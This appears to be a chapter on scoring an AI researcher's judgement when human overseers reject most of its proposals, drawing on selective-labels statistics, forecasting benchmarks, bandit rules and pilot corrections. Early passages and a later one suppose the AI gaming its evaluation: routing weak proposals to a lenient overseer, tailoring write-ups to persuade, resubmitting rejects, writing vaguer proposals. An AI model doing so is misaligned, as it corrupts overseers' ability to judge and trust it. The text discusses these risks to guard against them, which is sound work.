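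Shared blind spots are harder to fix. Overseers at one lab often have similar training and read the same papers, so they may all reject the same unfamiliar ideas. If 16 of the lenient overseer's 20 rejected proposals would have worked instead of six, the true success rate would be 58%, but the lab would have the same data and still estimate 48%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts agree, assuming that cases they consistently reject would have turned out badly. Counting all 20 of the lenient overseer's rejections as failures gives 42%, which would be 16 points too low if the overseers shared this blind spot. Adding more overseers helps only if some of them would approve the kind of proposal that the others reject. Otherwise the lab has to run some of those proposals to find out whether they work.

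An AI researcher can also learn how its overseers behave, which defendants can rarely do with judges. If it can choose its overseer, it may send its weakest proposals to the lenient one, since any overseer would approve its best ones. The lenient overseer would then receive worse proposals than the strict one, making the estimate too low. Even if it can't choose, it may tailor each write-up to the overseer, so that approval rates partly reflect how well it persuades each one. The lab can prevent both problems by fixing a proposal's text before randomly assigning an overseer, and by not telling the AI researcher who the overseer is.

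If the AI researcher resubmits the strict overseer's rejected ideas to the lenient overseer, those rejects are added to the lenient overseer's set of proposals. To prevent this, a lab should count each proposal only under the overseer who read it first, just as Angelova and colleagues used only the first bail hearing in each case. If a second overseer later approves the proposal, the lab can record the result separately.

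## Estimating outcomes without running the proposals

A lab with a single overseer and no computing time to spare can still estimate what would have happened if the team had run a rejected proposal. This counterfactual estimate can come from a statistical model, a language model, a panel of experts, or another group that later tried the same idea.

In the running example, the AI researcher's score is $0.36 + 0.4\hat{q}$, where $\hat{q}$ is the estimated success rate of the 80 rejected proposals.

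Suppose a statistical model fitted to the approved proposals predicts that 50% of the rejected ones would have worked, which gives a score of 56%. A panel of the overseers who rejected them estimates 10%, which gives a score of 40%. If 30% would actually have worked, the true score is 48%, so the score based on the model is 8 points too high and the one based on the panel is 8 points too low.

### Models fitted to approved proposals

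Lenders use models of this kind to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. The simplest version is outcome regression. The analyst measures how recorded features relate to success among approved cases, then applies the same relationship to the rejected ones. Suppose the only useful feature in the lab's log is whether a proposal cited earlier evidence for its idea.

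| | Approved | Worked | Rejected | Predicted to work | Would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 90 | 60 (67%) | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Cited none | 30 | 12 (40%) | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| All | 120 | 72 (60%) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 24 (30%) |

The model predicts 50% instead of 60% because it allows for the weaker evidence behind most rejected proposals. That removes a third of the gap between 60% and the true 30%. To remove all of it, the recorded features $X$ would have to explain the rejections so well that, among proposals with the same features, rejected ones would succeed as often as approved ones:

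$$\Pr(Y^*=1 \mid X, D=0) = \Pr(Y^*=1 \mid X, D=1).$$

Unobservables violate this assumption. In both rows of the table, the overseers had other reasons for doubt that they didn't write down, and those reasons were often good.

An analyst can also reweight the approved proposals so that they stand in for the rejected ones. Overseers approved 90 of the 120 proposals that cited evidence, so each success among them counts for 120/90, or 1.33. They approved 30 of the 80 that cited none, so each success there counts for 2.67. The total is $60 \times 1.33 + 12 \times 2.67 = 112$ successes out of 200, which is 56% again. This is the same formula as for randomized approval, where the lab sets the approval probabilities itself, except that the analyst has to estimate them from the same incomplete log.

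Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. If $\hat{m}(X_i)$ is the predicted chance that proposal $i$ works and $\hat{e}(X_i)$ is its estimated approval probability, the score is

$$\hat{\theta}_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{m}(X_i) + \frac{D_i}{\hat{e}(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the prediction errors on approved proposals. The second term is zero for rejected proposals because $D_i = 0$. The result is right on average if either the predictions or the approval probabilities are right. Suppose an analyst carelessly predicts a 60% chance of success for every proposal, or 120 successes. Approved proposals that cited evidence produced six more successes than predicted, which adds $6 \times 1.33 = 8$. Approved proposals that cited none produced six fewer than predicted, which subtracts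 $6 \times 2.67 = 16$. The corrected total is again 112, or 56%.

The method corrects the careless predictions, but the score is still 8 points too high. "Doubly robust" means that the estimate stays accurate if one of the two models is wrong, but here both models lack information that the overseers did not share.

All three methods also need every kind of proposal to have some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this is rarely true when experts control which outcomes anyone sees. If overseers never approve proposals for new model architectures, the analyst must extrapolate from the outcomes of other kinds of proposals.

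### A test with randomly approved loans

Checking such estimates requires lending to a random sample of applicants, including people the lender would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of borrowers accepted in the ordinary way. Judging all applicants by the accepted ones would have overstated the share who repay by 27 percentage points.

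Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test several ways of estimating how accurate a credit-scoring model is across all applicants. A lab faces the same task if it wants a Brier score for the AI researcher's forecasts on all its proposals, including the rejected ones. Ignoring rejected applicants gave estimates of the Brier score with a typical error of 0.031. Reweighting was slightly worse, at 0.035, and doubly robust estimation was worst, at 0.051. The best method, with an error of 0.007, was to take each rejected applicant's default risk from an earlier scoring model, draw outcomes at random with those probabilities, and average over many draws.

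The poor result for doubly robust estimation may not carry over to a research lab. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt the method to credit data, and Monedo recorded 2,409 features per application, which makes both of the method's component models hard to fit. The best method's good result may not carry over either, because Monedo's approvals were fully automated. Its records therefore probably contained most of the information behind its decisions, while a research overseer's log contains much less.

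The study also tested whether guessing the missing outcomes helps train a better scoring model. Only four of nine corrections did better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. Marking every rejected applicant as a defaulter did worst.

Some corrections try to allow for unobservables. In parceling, the analyst assumes that rejected cases are worse than approved cases with the same predicted score, and chooses by how much. Cutting the model's prediction from 50% to 30% would give exactly the right score in the running example, but the analyst couldn't work out from the log that 20 points is the right amount. The Heckman model estimates approval and outcome together, and assumes that the unrecorded influences on both follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, it produced better scoring models than their own method only when hidden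 information had changed more than 20% of the decisions. That may be common where a person decides every case, but on Monedo's data the Heckman model was barely better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

### Language models that forecast results

A language model can forecast a proposal's outcome from its full text instead of a few recorded features. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts on ideas with known results in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked models which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and given summaries of related earlier papers, picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it and other models of the time did about as well as guessing.

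Human experts did no better than guessing either. On 45 pairs from language processing, the majority vote of five researchers was right in 22 cases (48.9%), while the trained system was right in 29 (64.4%). The sample is small, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Still, counting only the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised the human score to just 60%. An overseer's confidence that a rejected idea would have failed is therefore weak evidence unless she has a record of accurate predictions.

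The test most relevant to a lab used unpublished ideas that other researchers had implemented. The system had to predict whether each idea would beat a standard method, which is close to predicting whether a proposal will meet its success criterion. It was right for 21 of 33 ideas (63.6%). With so few cases, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the result doesn't rule out guessing.

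*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) extended the approach to 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A trained model with only 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. But both systems learned from ideas that somebody had chosen to run and publish. Like the data for a statistical model fitted to approved proposals, their training data included no results for the kinds of ideas that everybody turns down.

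More recent models forecast fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning competitions, and ran them all. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in results. The task was probably easier than judging real proposals, because the proposing models were told to make the score worse in half of the cases, whereas a lab's AI researcher recommends only ideas it expects to help.

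All five forecasting models underestimated large changes. For Opus 5.5, the predicted change was on average about 0.6 times the actual one. Some underestimation is normal for any imperfect forecaster, but it can cause errors when a lab compares forecasts with a threshold. If removing near-duplicate documents would gain 2.4 points, a typical forecast would be about 1.5 points, and the lab would wrongly record a failure against its 2-point criterion. The lab should instead ask the forecaster for the probability that each proposal meets its criterion, and add up the probabilities.

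Giving the model results from earlier experiments improves its forecasts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings. In the five settings where they also gave the model past results from the same setting, this raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of new experiments from 0.51 to 0.77.

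Records from a different setting helped less and sometimes misled. A simple method that averages the results of similar experiments once predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve a system called Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly without any past results. A lab's records come from approved proposals, so they can mislead a forecaster in the same way if the rejected proposals differ in something that affects success.

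### Leniency and shared errors

A forecaster's score can depend more on its leniency than on its skill. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and removed the results. They asked twelve models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis, and compared the answers with the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones.

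The reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect flaws that nobody could have seen in a proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The twelve models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than today's best. Soundness also differs from success, because a well-designed experiment can show that an idea fails.

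Such leniency could inflate an AI researcher's track record. Suppose a forecaster judged success with the same error rates. By a rough calculation, under the ordinary instructions it would approve about 22 of the 24 rejected proposals that would have worked and 41 of the 56 that wouldn't, giving the AI researcher a score of 68% when the true figure is 48%. With the question worded strictly, it would approve about 9 and 11, and the score would drop 22 points to 46%. The strict score is close to the true one only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

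The forecaster may also share the AI researcher's errors. If both expect a technique to work because the same misleading papers were in their training data, the forecaster will support the proposal without adding evidence. In the extreme case, the lab uses the AI researcher's own forecasts. If those average 70% for the rejected proposals, the score is 64%, but the lab has assumed the judgement it wanted to test is sound. Even in rTaste, where the forecasts were informative, a fresh copy of the proposing model forecast about as well as the original, so a copy is hardly an independent check.

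Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, a model's forecasts for its own proposals were no more optimistic than other models' forecasts for the same proposals. But the test compares models with one another, so it can't detect a mistake that all of them make. A lab can look for shared mistakes by checking whether the forecaster and the AI researcher tend to be wrong about the same approved proposals, since it has results for those. This check would miss mistakes that affect only the kinds of proposals that overseers reject.

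### Asking experts

Experts can use knowledge that isn't in the log. In the running example, the panel of overseers knows about the failed attempt at someone's last job and the bug in a proposed script, information the statistical model lacks. But the overseers are judging their own decisions. They estimate that a proposal would have failed based on the same belief that led them to reject it, and they may be reluctant to say that they turned down good work. Their 10% estimate is therefore likely to be too low, which would make the AI researcher's score too low as well.

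Outside experts have no decision to defend, but they can err in the other direction. An earlier study found that researchers rated ideas written by an AI system higher than ideas written by human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the AI ideas still rated higher after people carried them out. They randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

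| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended slightly behind, but with 43 ideas that reversal could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores, because the study compares each idea's score before and after execution. Reviewers' ratings before execution also predicted poorly which individual ideas would do well. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current models. The study does show that experts can overrate proposals that read well. A lab that asks outsiders to judge an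 AI researcher's rejected proposals from the text alone may therefore score the AI too highly.

### Preferences and consistent decisions

An expert's preference for one proposal over another is easier to collect than a forecast. The TASTE benchmark consists of 92 such preferences, which Baig and colleagues collected from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts, and most other models were close to chance. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the expert whose preference they were checking, then compared the two scores.

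Such preferences compare proposals that nobody ran, so a lab can't use them to fill in missing outcomes. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the better proposal of a pair would have met its criterion. A researcher may also prefer an important long shot to a dull project that is more likely to succeed.

The models did especially badly on pairs of proposals that addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that addressed different questions and 60% of all pairs, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 that addressed the same question. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. This weakness matters for overruled proposals because the overseer's replacement often addresses the same question as the AI researcher's proposal, but 18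 pairs are too few to measure it well. Models do better on problems with quick, clear results. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well they choose experiments on tasks that are easy to verify, and the best model, Opus 5.5, outperformed human experts.

A lab can also infer expert opinion from past decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* fills in missing outcomes where experts agree, and it finds those cases with a model that predicts the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of approval, the analyst records the outcome that the experts expected. For the remaining cases, the analyst uses reweighted real outcomes.

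Agreement among experts is hard to observe directly because usually only one expert has judged each case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inferring it by checking whether a predicted decision depends on the past decisions of many experts or of only a few. The method was tested on calls to a child abuse hotline, where workers decide which reports to investigate.

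Suppose 40 of the 80 rejected proposals are of kinds that overseers consistently reject, and the lab counts these 40 as failures. It applies the model's 50% to the other 40, which adds 20 successes and gives a score of 92/200, or 46%. If 6 proposals in the first group and 18 in the second would have worked, the lab has missed six successes in the first and counted two too many in the second. These errors partly cancel, so the score is closer to the truth than 56%.

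The method fails if the overseers share a blind spot, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that observed data alone can't show whether they do.

### Results from other groups

Sometimes another group tests an idea that the lab rejected. Suppose a university group reports that removing near-duplicates raised its model's mathematics score by three points. This may not show that the AI researcher's proposal would have succeeded, because the university group may have used a larger model, a different test or a better cleaning script, and it may have tried several versions before one worked. The lab should use the result to label the rejected proposal only if the two experiments are similar enough that the proposal's original success criterion still makes sense.

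The results that reach the lab are also a biased sample, because groups publish successes more often than failures. Suppose other groups try 40 of the 80 rejected ideas, and 12 of them work, the same 30% as among all 80. If the groups publish three quarters of the successes and one quarter of the failures, the lab sees nine successes and seven failures, a success rate of 9/16, or 56%. Applying that rate to all 80 rejected proposals gives 45 successes and a score of 117/200, or 58.5%, which is more than 10 points too high.

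Journal editors may not be the main cause of this imbalance. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* followed 472 drug trials that researchers had submitted to eight medical journals. The journals published 20.9% of the trials with positive results and 20.5% of those with negative results. However, 61% of the submissions had positive results. Researchers may never have submitted some negative results for publication, in which case no search of the literature would find them.

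Studies of rejected manuscripts show how hard it is to judge gatekeepers by later outcomes. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62. Other journals eventually published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition. The 14 most cited papers were all among the rejections. Editors had turned down 12 of these without sending them to reviewers (Bloom, 2014, *Peer review and gatekeeping*).

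The journals had rejected 92% of the manuscripts that were eventually published, so if they had chosen at random, they would still have had about a one in three chance of rejecting all 14 of the most influential papers. The finding is therefore not evidence that the journals were worse than chance at spotting such papers, or that they were good at it. Across the whole sample, though, papers with more favourable reviews later received more citations. Anyone judging a lab's overseers by the famous ideas they turned down would likewise need to check how many ideas they turned down in total.

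Many rejected manuscripts can't be found. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, rejected 1,264 papers in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) traced only 680 of them, one of which had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* traced about 40% of the manuscripts rejected by a social simulation journal, and found that those published elsewhere received fewer citations on average than the papers the journal had accepted. Citations are also a doubtful comparison. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains that authors may use the reviewers' comments to improve a rejected paper, and that the journal that eventually publishes it affects how often it is cited. A rejected research idea can likewise improve before another group runs it.

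Some recent benchmarks score AI proposals by whether researchers later pursue similar ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research published up to 2025, with papers from the same fields in 2026. The AI systems were better at finding the directions a field would work on than at proposing the concrete approaches it would take. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 52 topics (*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*). One family of models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but it also made broader forecasts, which are easier to match with some later paper. An AI researcher could therefore raise its score by writing vaguer proposals. A match also shows only that other people found an idea worth trying, not that it worked.

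The safest way to use outside results is to fill in the outcomes of rejected proposals that closely match a published result and leave the other outcomes missing. In the example, the nine published successes raise the lower bound on the AI researcher's success rate from 36% to 40.5%, and the seven published failures lower the upper bound from 76% to 72.5%. This range includes the true rate of 48%, and it is valid regardless of how often other groups publish their failures.

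## Spending a small budget on pilots of rejected proposals

A lab that distrusts estimates and can't run many full experiments can test rejected proposals with pilots, which are short or small-scale versions of the proposed experiments. It sets aside a small, fixed amount of computing or staff time for them, called an exploratory budget. For the proposal to remove near-duplicate documents, a pilot might train a much smaller model on a tenth of the data. The lab has to decide which proposals to pilot and how far to trust the results.

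### Letting the AI researcher choose

Suppose the budget covers pilots of 16 of the 80 rejected proposals in the running example, and assume for now that a pilot always gives the same result as the full project. A lottery that gives every proposal an equal chance produces the right score on average, but about 11 of the 16 pilots will fail. A lab that also wants useful results may prefer to let the AI researcher pick the 16 proposals it rates highest.

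As in rTaste, the AI researcher's favourites will probably do better than the rest. Suppose 8 of the 16 favourites succeed, but only 16 of the other 64 rejected proposals would. With the 72 successes the lab already has, the true score is (72 + 8 + 16)/200, or 48%. A lab that applies the favourites' 50% success rate to all 80 rejected proposals would add 40 successes instead of 24 and get 112/200, or 56%. The better the AI researcher is at ranking its own rejected ideas, the more this method overstates its overall success rate.

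The AI researcher's favourite proposals may also resemble one another. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that when nine AI agents in an Anthropic project chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Spending the pilot budget on favourites reveals little about the kinds of ideas that the AI researcher ranks low.

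The lab can favour the AI researcher's choices and still get a fair score by using unequal odds. It could give each of the 16 favourites a one-in-two chance of being run and each of the other 64 a one-in-eight chance. It would then run about eight from each group. On average, four favourites succeed and count twice each, and two of the others succeed and count eight times each. That adds 24 successes and gives a score of 48%. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, compared with 8 for the even lottery, but the lab finds about six working ideas instead of five.

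### Rules that favour uncertain ideas

Statisticians call the task of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A common solution is an upper confidence bound rule, which ranks each option by the highest success rate that its record still makes plausible. If $\hat{p}$ is the success rate in $n$ attempts, a simple version of this bound is

$$\hat{p} + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

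Suppose 24 of a lab's 40 data-cleaning projects have worked, and two of its four projects on new model architectures. The upper bounds are 75% and 99%, so under the rule the lab runs an architecture project next, even though those projects have succeeded less often. If three of the next ten architecture projects work, the upper bound for architecture projects falls to 61% and the lab returns to data cleaning.

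Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied such a rule to 88,666 job applications at a large American company. Recruiters turned down 95% of applicants from their written applications alone, so the company never learned whether it would have hired them after an interview. The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and used them to choose among later ones. The first model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in its data, because it would learn more from their outcomes.

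| Who chooses | Interviews that lead to a hire | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Prediction only | 32% | 4.2% |
| Prediction plus bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The models' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the applicants they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues reweighted the results of similar applicants who were interviewed, which works only if recruiters had no important information missing from the data. That is plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the models saw. The company had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

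The bonus apparently lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points over the 16 months, although the estimates are noisy and the two models were level by the end. But it can help a lab or company notice change sooner. In a simulation, Li and colleagues made one group of applicants steadily better until the company would hire all of them. The model with the bonus detected the improvement faster, because the other model rarely chose anyone from groups with little record of success.

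The study also identified a danger in training such a rule only on the outcomes of cases that people have selected. Suppose the model recommends interviewing 50 theatre graduates and recruiters interview only the best five. Trained on those five, the model overrates theatre graduates and recommends more of them. A lab that trains the rule only on its approved projects will likewise overrate the kinds of proposals that overseers mostly reject, because it lacks the results that pilots of rejected proposals would supply.

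An upper confidence bound rule helps a lab find good ideas, but the proposals it picks are no more representative of the rejected proposals than the AI researcher's favourites are. A lab that also wants to score the rejected proposals should spend part of the budget on pilots chosen by lottery from all the safe ones.

### Starting lenient and becoming stricter

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long a lab should keep testing a kind of idea that has done badly so far. The paper covers the simple case where all proposals of one kind have the same unknown chance of success. A success gains $1-c$ units and a failure loses $c$, so running the proposals gives a net gain on average if that chance is above $c$. Rejecting a proposal gains nothing, and the lab doesn't learn whether it would have succeeded.

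If later gains count for somewhat less than immediate ones, the best policy is to accept the next proposal whenever the estimated success rate exceeds a threshold $c_n$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes seen so far. Wei proved that this threshold starts low and rises towards the break-even rate:

$$c_1 \leq c_2 \leq \dots \leq c.$$

For example, suppose the break-even rate is 40% and each proposal counts for 90% as much as the one before it. If one of the first three proposals has worked, the next has an estimated 33% chance of working, so running it loses 0.07 units on average. But if it works, the estimate rises to 50%, and running all later proposals of that kind would then be worth about 0.9 units. A one-in-three chance of that is worth 0.3 units, which is more than the expected loss, so the lab should run the proposal. If 10 of the first 30 have worked, the estimate is again 33%,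 but even three more successes in a row wouldn't lift it above 40%, so the lab should stop.

In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) worked out how fast an initially lenient approval threshold should tighten. Overseers who do the reverse, starting strict and planning to relax once an AI researcher has proved itself, may never see the results that would change their minds. A lab with several distinct kinds of proposal can apply a separate threshold to each.

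When the lab stops accepting a kind of proposal, it also stops learning how often that kind succeeds. The policy still allows stopping because it gives little weight to distant gains. Wei found that if distant gains count as much as immediate ones, the lab should never stop accepting entirely, whatever the record. The model also assumes that the chance of success never changes. But a new version of the AI researcher may be much better than the old one, so there is a practical reason to keep piloting a few proposals of every kind and to restart the count of evidence with each version.

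### Correcting for a pilot's errors

Pilots sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose that 70% of the proposals that would work pass their pilots, and so do 20% of those that wouldn't. If the lab pilots all 80 rejected proposals, about 17 of the 24 that would work pass, and so do about 11 of the 56 that wouldn't. That makes 28 passes, or 35% of the proposals, when only 30% would work.

The lab can recover it if it knows how often pilots err. If $q$ is the true success rate, the share that passes is $0.70q + 0.20(1-q)$. Setting this equal to 0.35 and solving gives

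$$q = \frac{0.35 - 0.20}{0.70 - 0.20} = 0.30.$$

Epidemiologists developed this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from AI judges, which make the same two kinds of mistake.

Their analysis also shows which way uncorrected results err. With these error rates, raw pass rates are too high when fewer than 40% of proposals would work and too low when more would. Using the uncorrected 35% gives the AI researcher a score of 50%, which is 2 points too high. But if timid overseers had rejected 64 proposals that would have worked, 48 of the 80 would pass, and the score would be 60% instead of 68%, so the uncorrected results would greatly understate the overseers' mistakes.

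The correction increases random error because it divides by the gap between the pass rates of good and bad proposals, here 0.5. Even if the lab knew both rates exactly, 80 pilots would give the overall score a margin of error of about 7 points. If the lab had to estimate the rates by piloting the 120 approved proposals, the margin would be about 10 points. If a pilot costs a fifth as much as a full run, 80 pilots cost the same as 16 full runs, which give a margin of 8 points and need no correction. Pilots that pass 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones would be better value, with a margin of about 5 points after the same calibration.

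The lab should spend most of its calibration effort on projects that failed. Most rejected proposals in the example are bad, so uncertainty about how many bad ones pass affects the variance about six times as much as uncertainty about how many good ones pass. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for dividing the effort. In one of their examples, estimating the true rate with an interval 10 points wide takes about 200 cases with known answers, which is more than many labs will have.

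### Error rates that don't carry over

A lab normally learns its pilots' error rates from approved proposals, since those have full results. It can use these rates to correct the pilot results of rejected proposals, even if rejected proposals succeed less often. However, good proposals must be as likely to pass a pilot in the rejected group as in the approved group, and the same must be true of bad proposals.

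This condition can fail when overseers have private knowledge. An experienced overseer may reject ideas that she knows look good on small models but fail on large ones. Rejected bad proposals would then pass pilots more often than approved bad proposals. If 30% of the rejected bad proposals pass instead of 20%, about 34 of the 80 proposals pass. The formula, still using 20%, gives a success rate of 45%, and the AI researcher's score is 54%, which is 6 points too high.

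The weaker the pilot, the more such a mismatch matters. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this for AI judges using the gap between the two pass rates, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When one judge marked biology answers from two models, the gap was 0.53 for the first model's answers and 0.18 for the second's. In one of Fiedler's tests, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on just one model's answers ranked the more accurate model lower with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large mismatch, correcting the scores was worse than leaving them alone.

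Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on the calibration data also apply to other cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same formula to correct an AI judge's count of similar pairs of review comments. Its calibration data included no pairs of two human comments, so applying the error rates to such pairs was, in the paper's words, a "plausible but untested assumption".

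A lab can test the assumption by running some rejected proposals in full after their pilots, chosen at random from both those that passed and those that failed. Suppose it runs eight of the 28 that passed, of which five work, and eight of the 52 that failed, of which one works. That implies $28 \times 5/8 + 52 \times 1/8 = 24$ successes and a score of 48%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This estimate doesn't use error rates from approved proposals. If the lab ran only the 28 that passed, as it naturally might, it would find 17 successes. Counting the other 52 as failures would then give 89/200, or 44.5%.

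### Stopping early and keeping the best result

Labs rarely give every idea the same number of attempts. They repeat what worked and drop what didn't, which affects the average even when each result is accurate.

Take a research direction whose runs succeed half the time. The lab tries it once, and tries it again only if the first run succeeds. Half the time the first run fails, and the recorded rate stays at 0%. Otherwise there is a second run, and the recorded rate ends at 100% or 50% with equal probability, which averages 75%. The overall average is

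$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.75 = 37.5\%.$$

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens under many rules that favour options with good results, including upper confidence bound rules. An option that does well early by luck gets more runs, which pull its average back towards the truth, but one that does badly by luck is no longer tested, so its average stays too low.

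That result holds for an option chosen beforehand and a fixed total number of runs. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that other common habits, such as stopping as soon as something works or reporting whichever option did best, push the average up.

| What the lab does with a direction that works half the time | Average recorded success rate |
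|---|---|
| Runs it once | 50% |
| Runs it again only after a success | 37.5% |
| Repeats it until the first success | 69% |
| Runs it twice and reports the better result | 75% |

Keeping the best of many attempts can make a worthless idea look good. Suppose removing near-duplicates has no effect, but chance moves the measured gain by about one point from run to run. A single run has a 2% chance of passing the 2-point threshold. The chance that at least one run passes rises to 21% with ten runs and 90% with a hundred. Wen and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in their agents, which sometimes trained a model from many random starting points, kept the best scorer and used it to train the next model.

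These biases can partly cancel, and a lab that both drops failures early and reports its best results can't easily tell which is larger. The simplest protection is to score each proposal on its first valid pilot, or on a number of runs fixed in advance. The team can still improve an idea after that and test the final version once on new data. Pooling all the runs also works when every direction has the same chance of success. For example, 100 directions like the one above would produce about 150 runs and 75 successes, or 50%. When those chances differ, pooling gives too much weight to the good directions, because the lab repeats them more.

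### A large gain that did not transfer

The Anthropic project shows how much can change between a small test and a full one. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each training run took less than two hours. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

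Wen and colleagues then moved two of the agents' methods from chat data to mathematics and coding. Both worked on mathematics, and only one failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. In the small setting, this method had closed 78% of the gap between training on the weak model's judgements and training on correct answers. On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the test score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic says the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

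A lab that used the small test as its label would have recorded a clear success. But the production test is weak evidence that the method can't work at scale, because it covered one method, and the data and training system changed along with the model. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences.

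Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. In the same project, ideas that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in-context learning (teaching a model through examples in its prompt) mostly failed. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the small models' limited abilities and think such ideas might work on more capable models. If an overseer had rejected one of these ideas, a pilot would have seemed to confirm that decision.

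### What pilots favour and what they undersell

Pilots are most reliable for ideas that show their effect quickly, on a small model and on an existing test. Similarly, The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers its weak-to-strong problem unusually well suited to automation because most alignment problems are much harder to define and measure. A conceptual proposal may have nothing to pilot. Sound work will tend to fail a one-day pilot if its benefits take a year to appear or appear only in large models.

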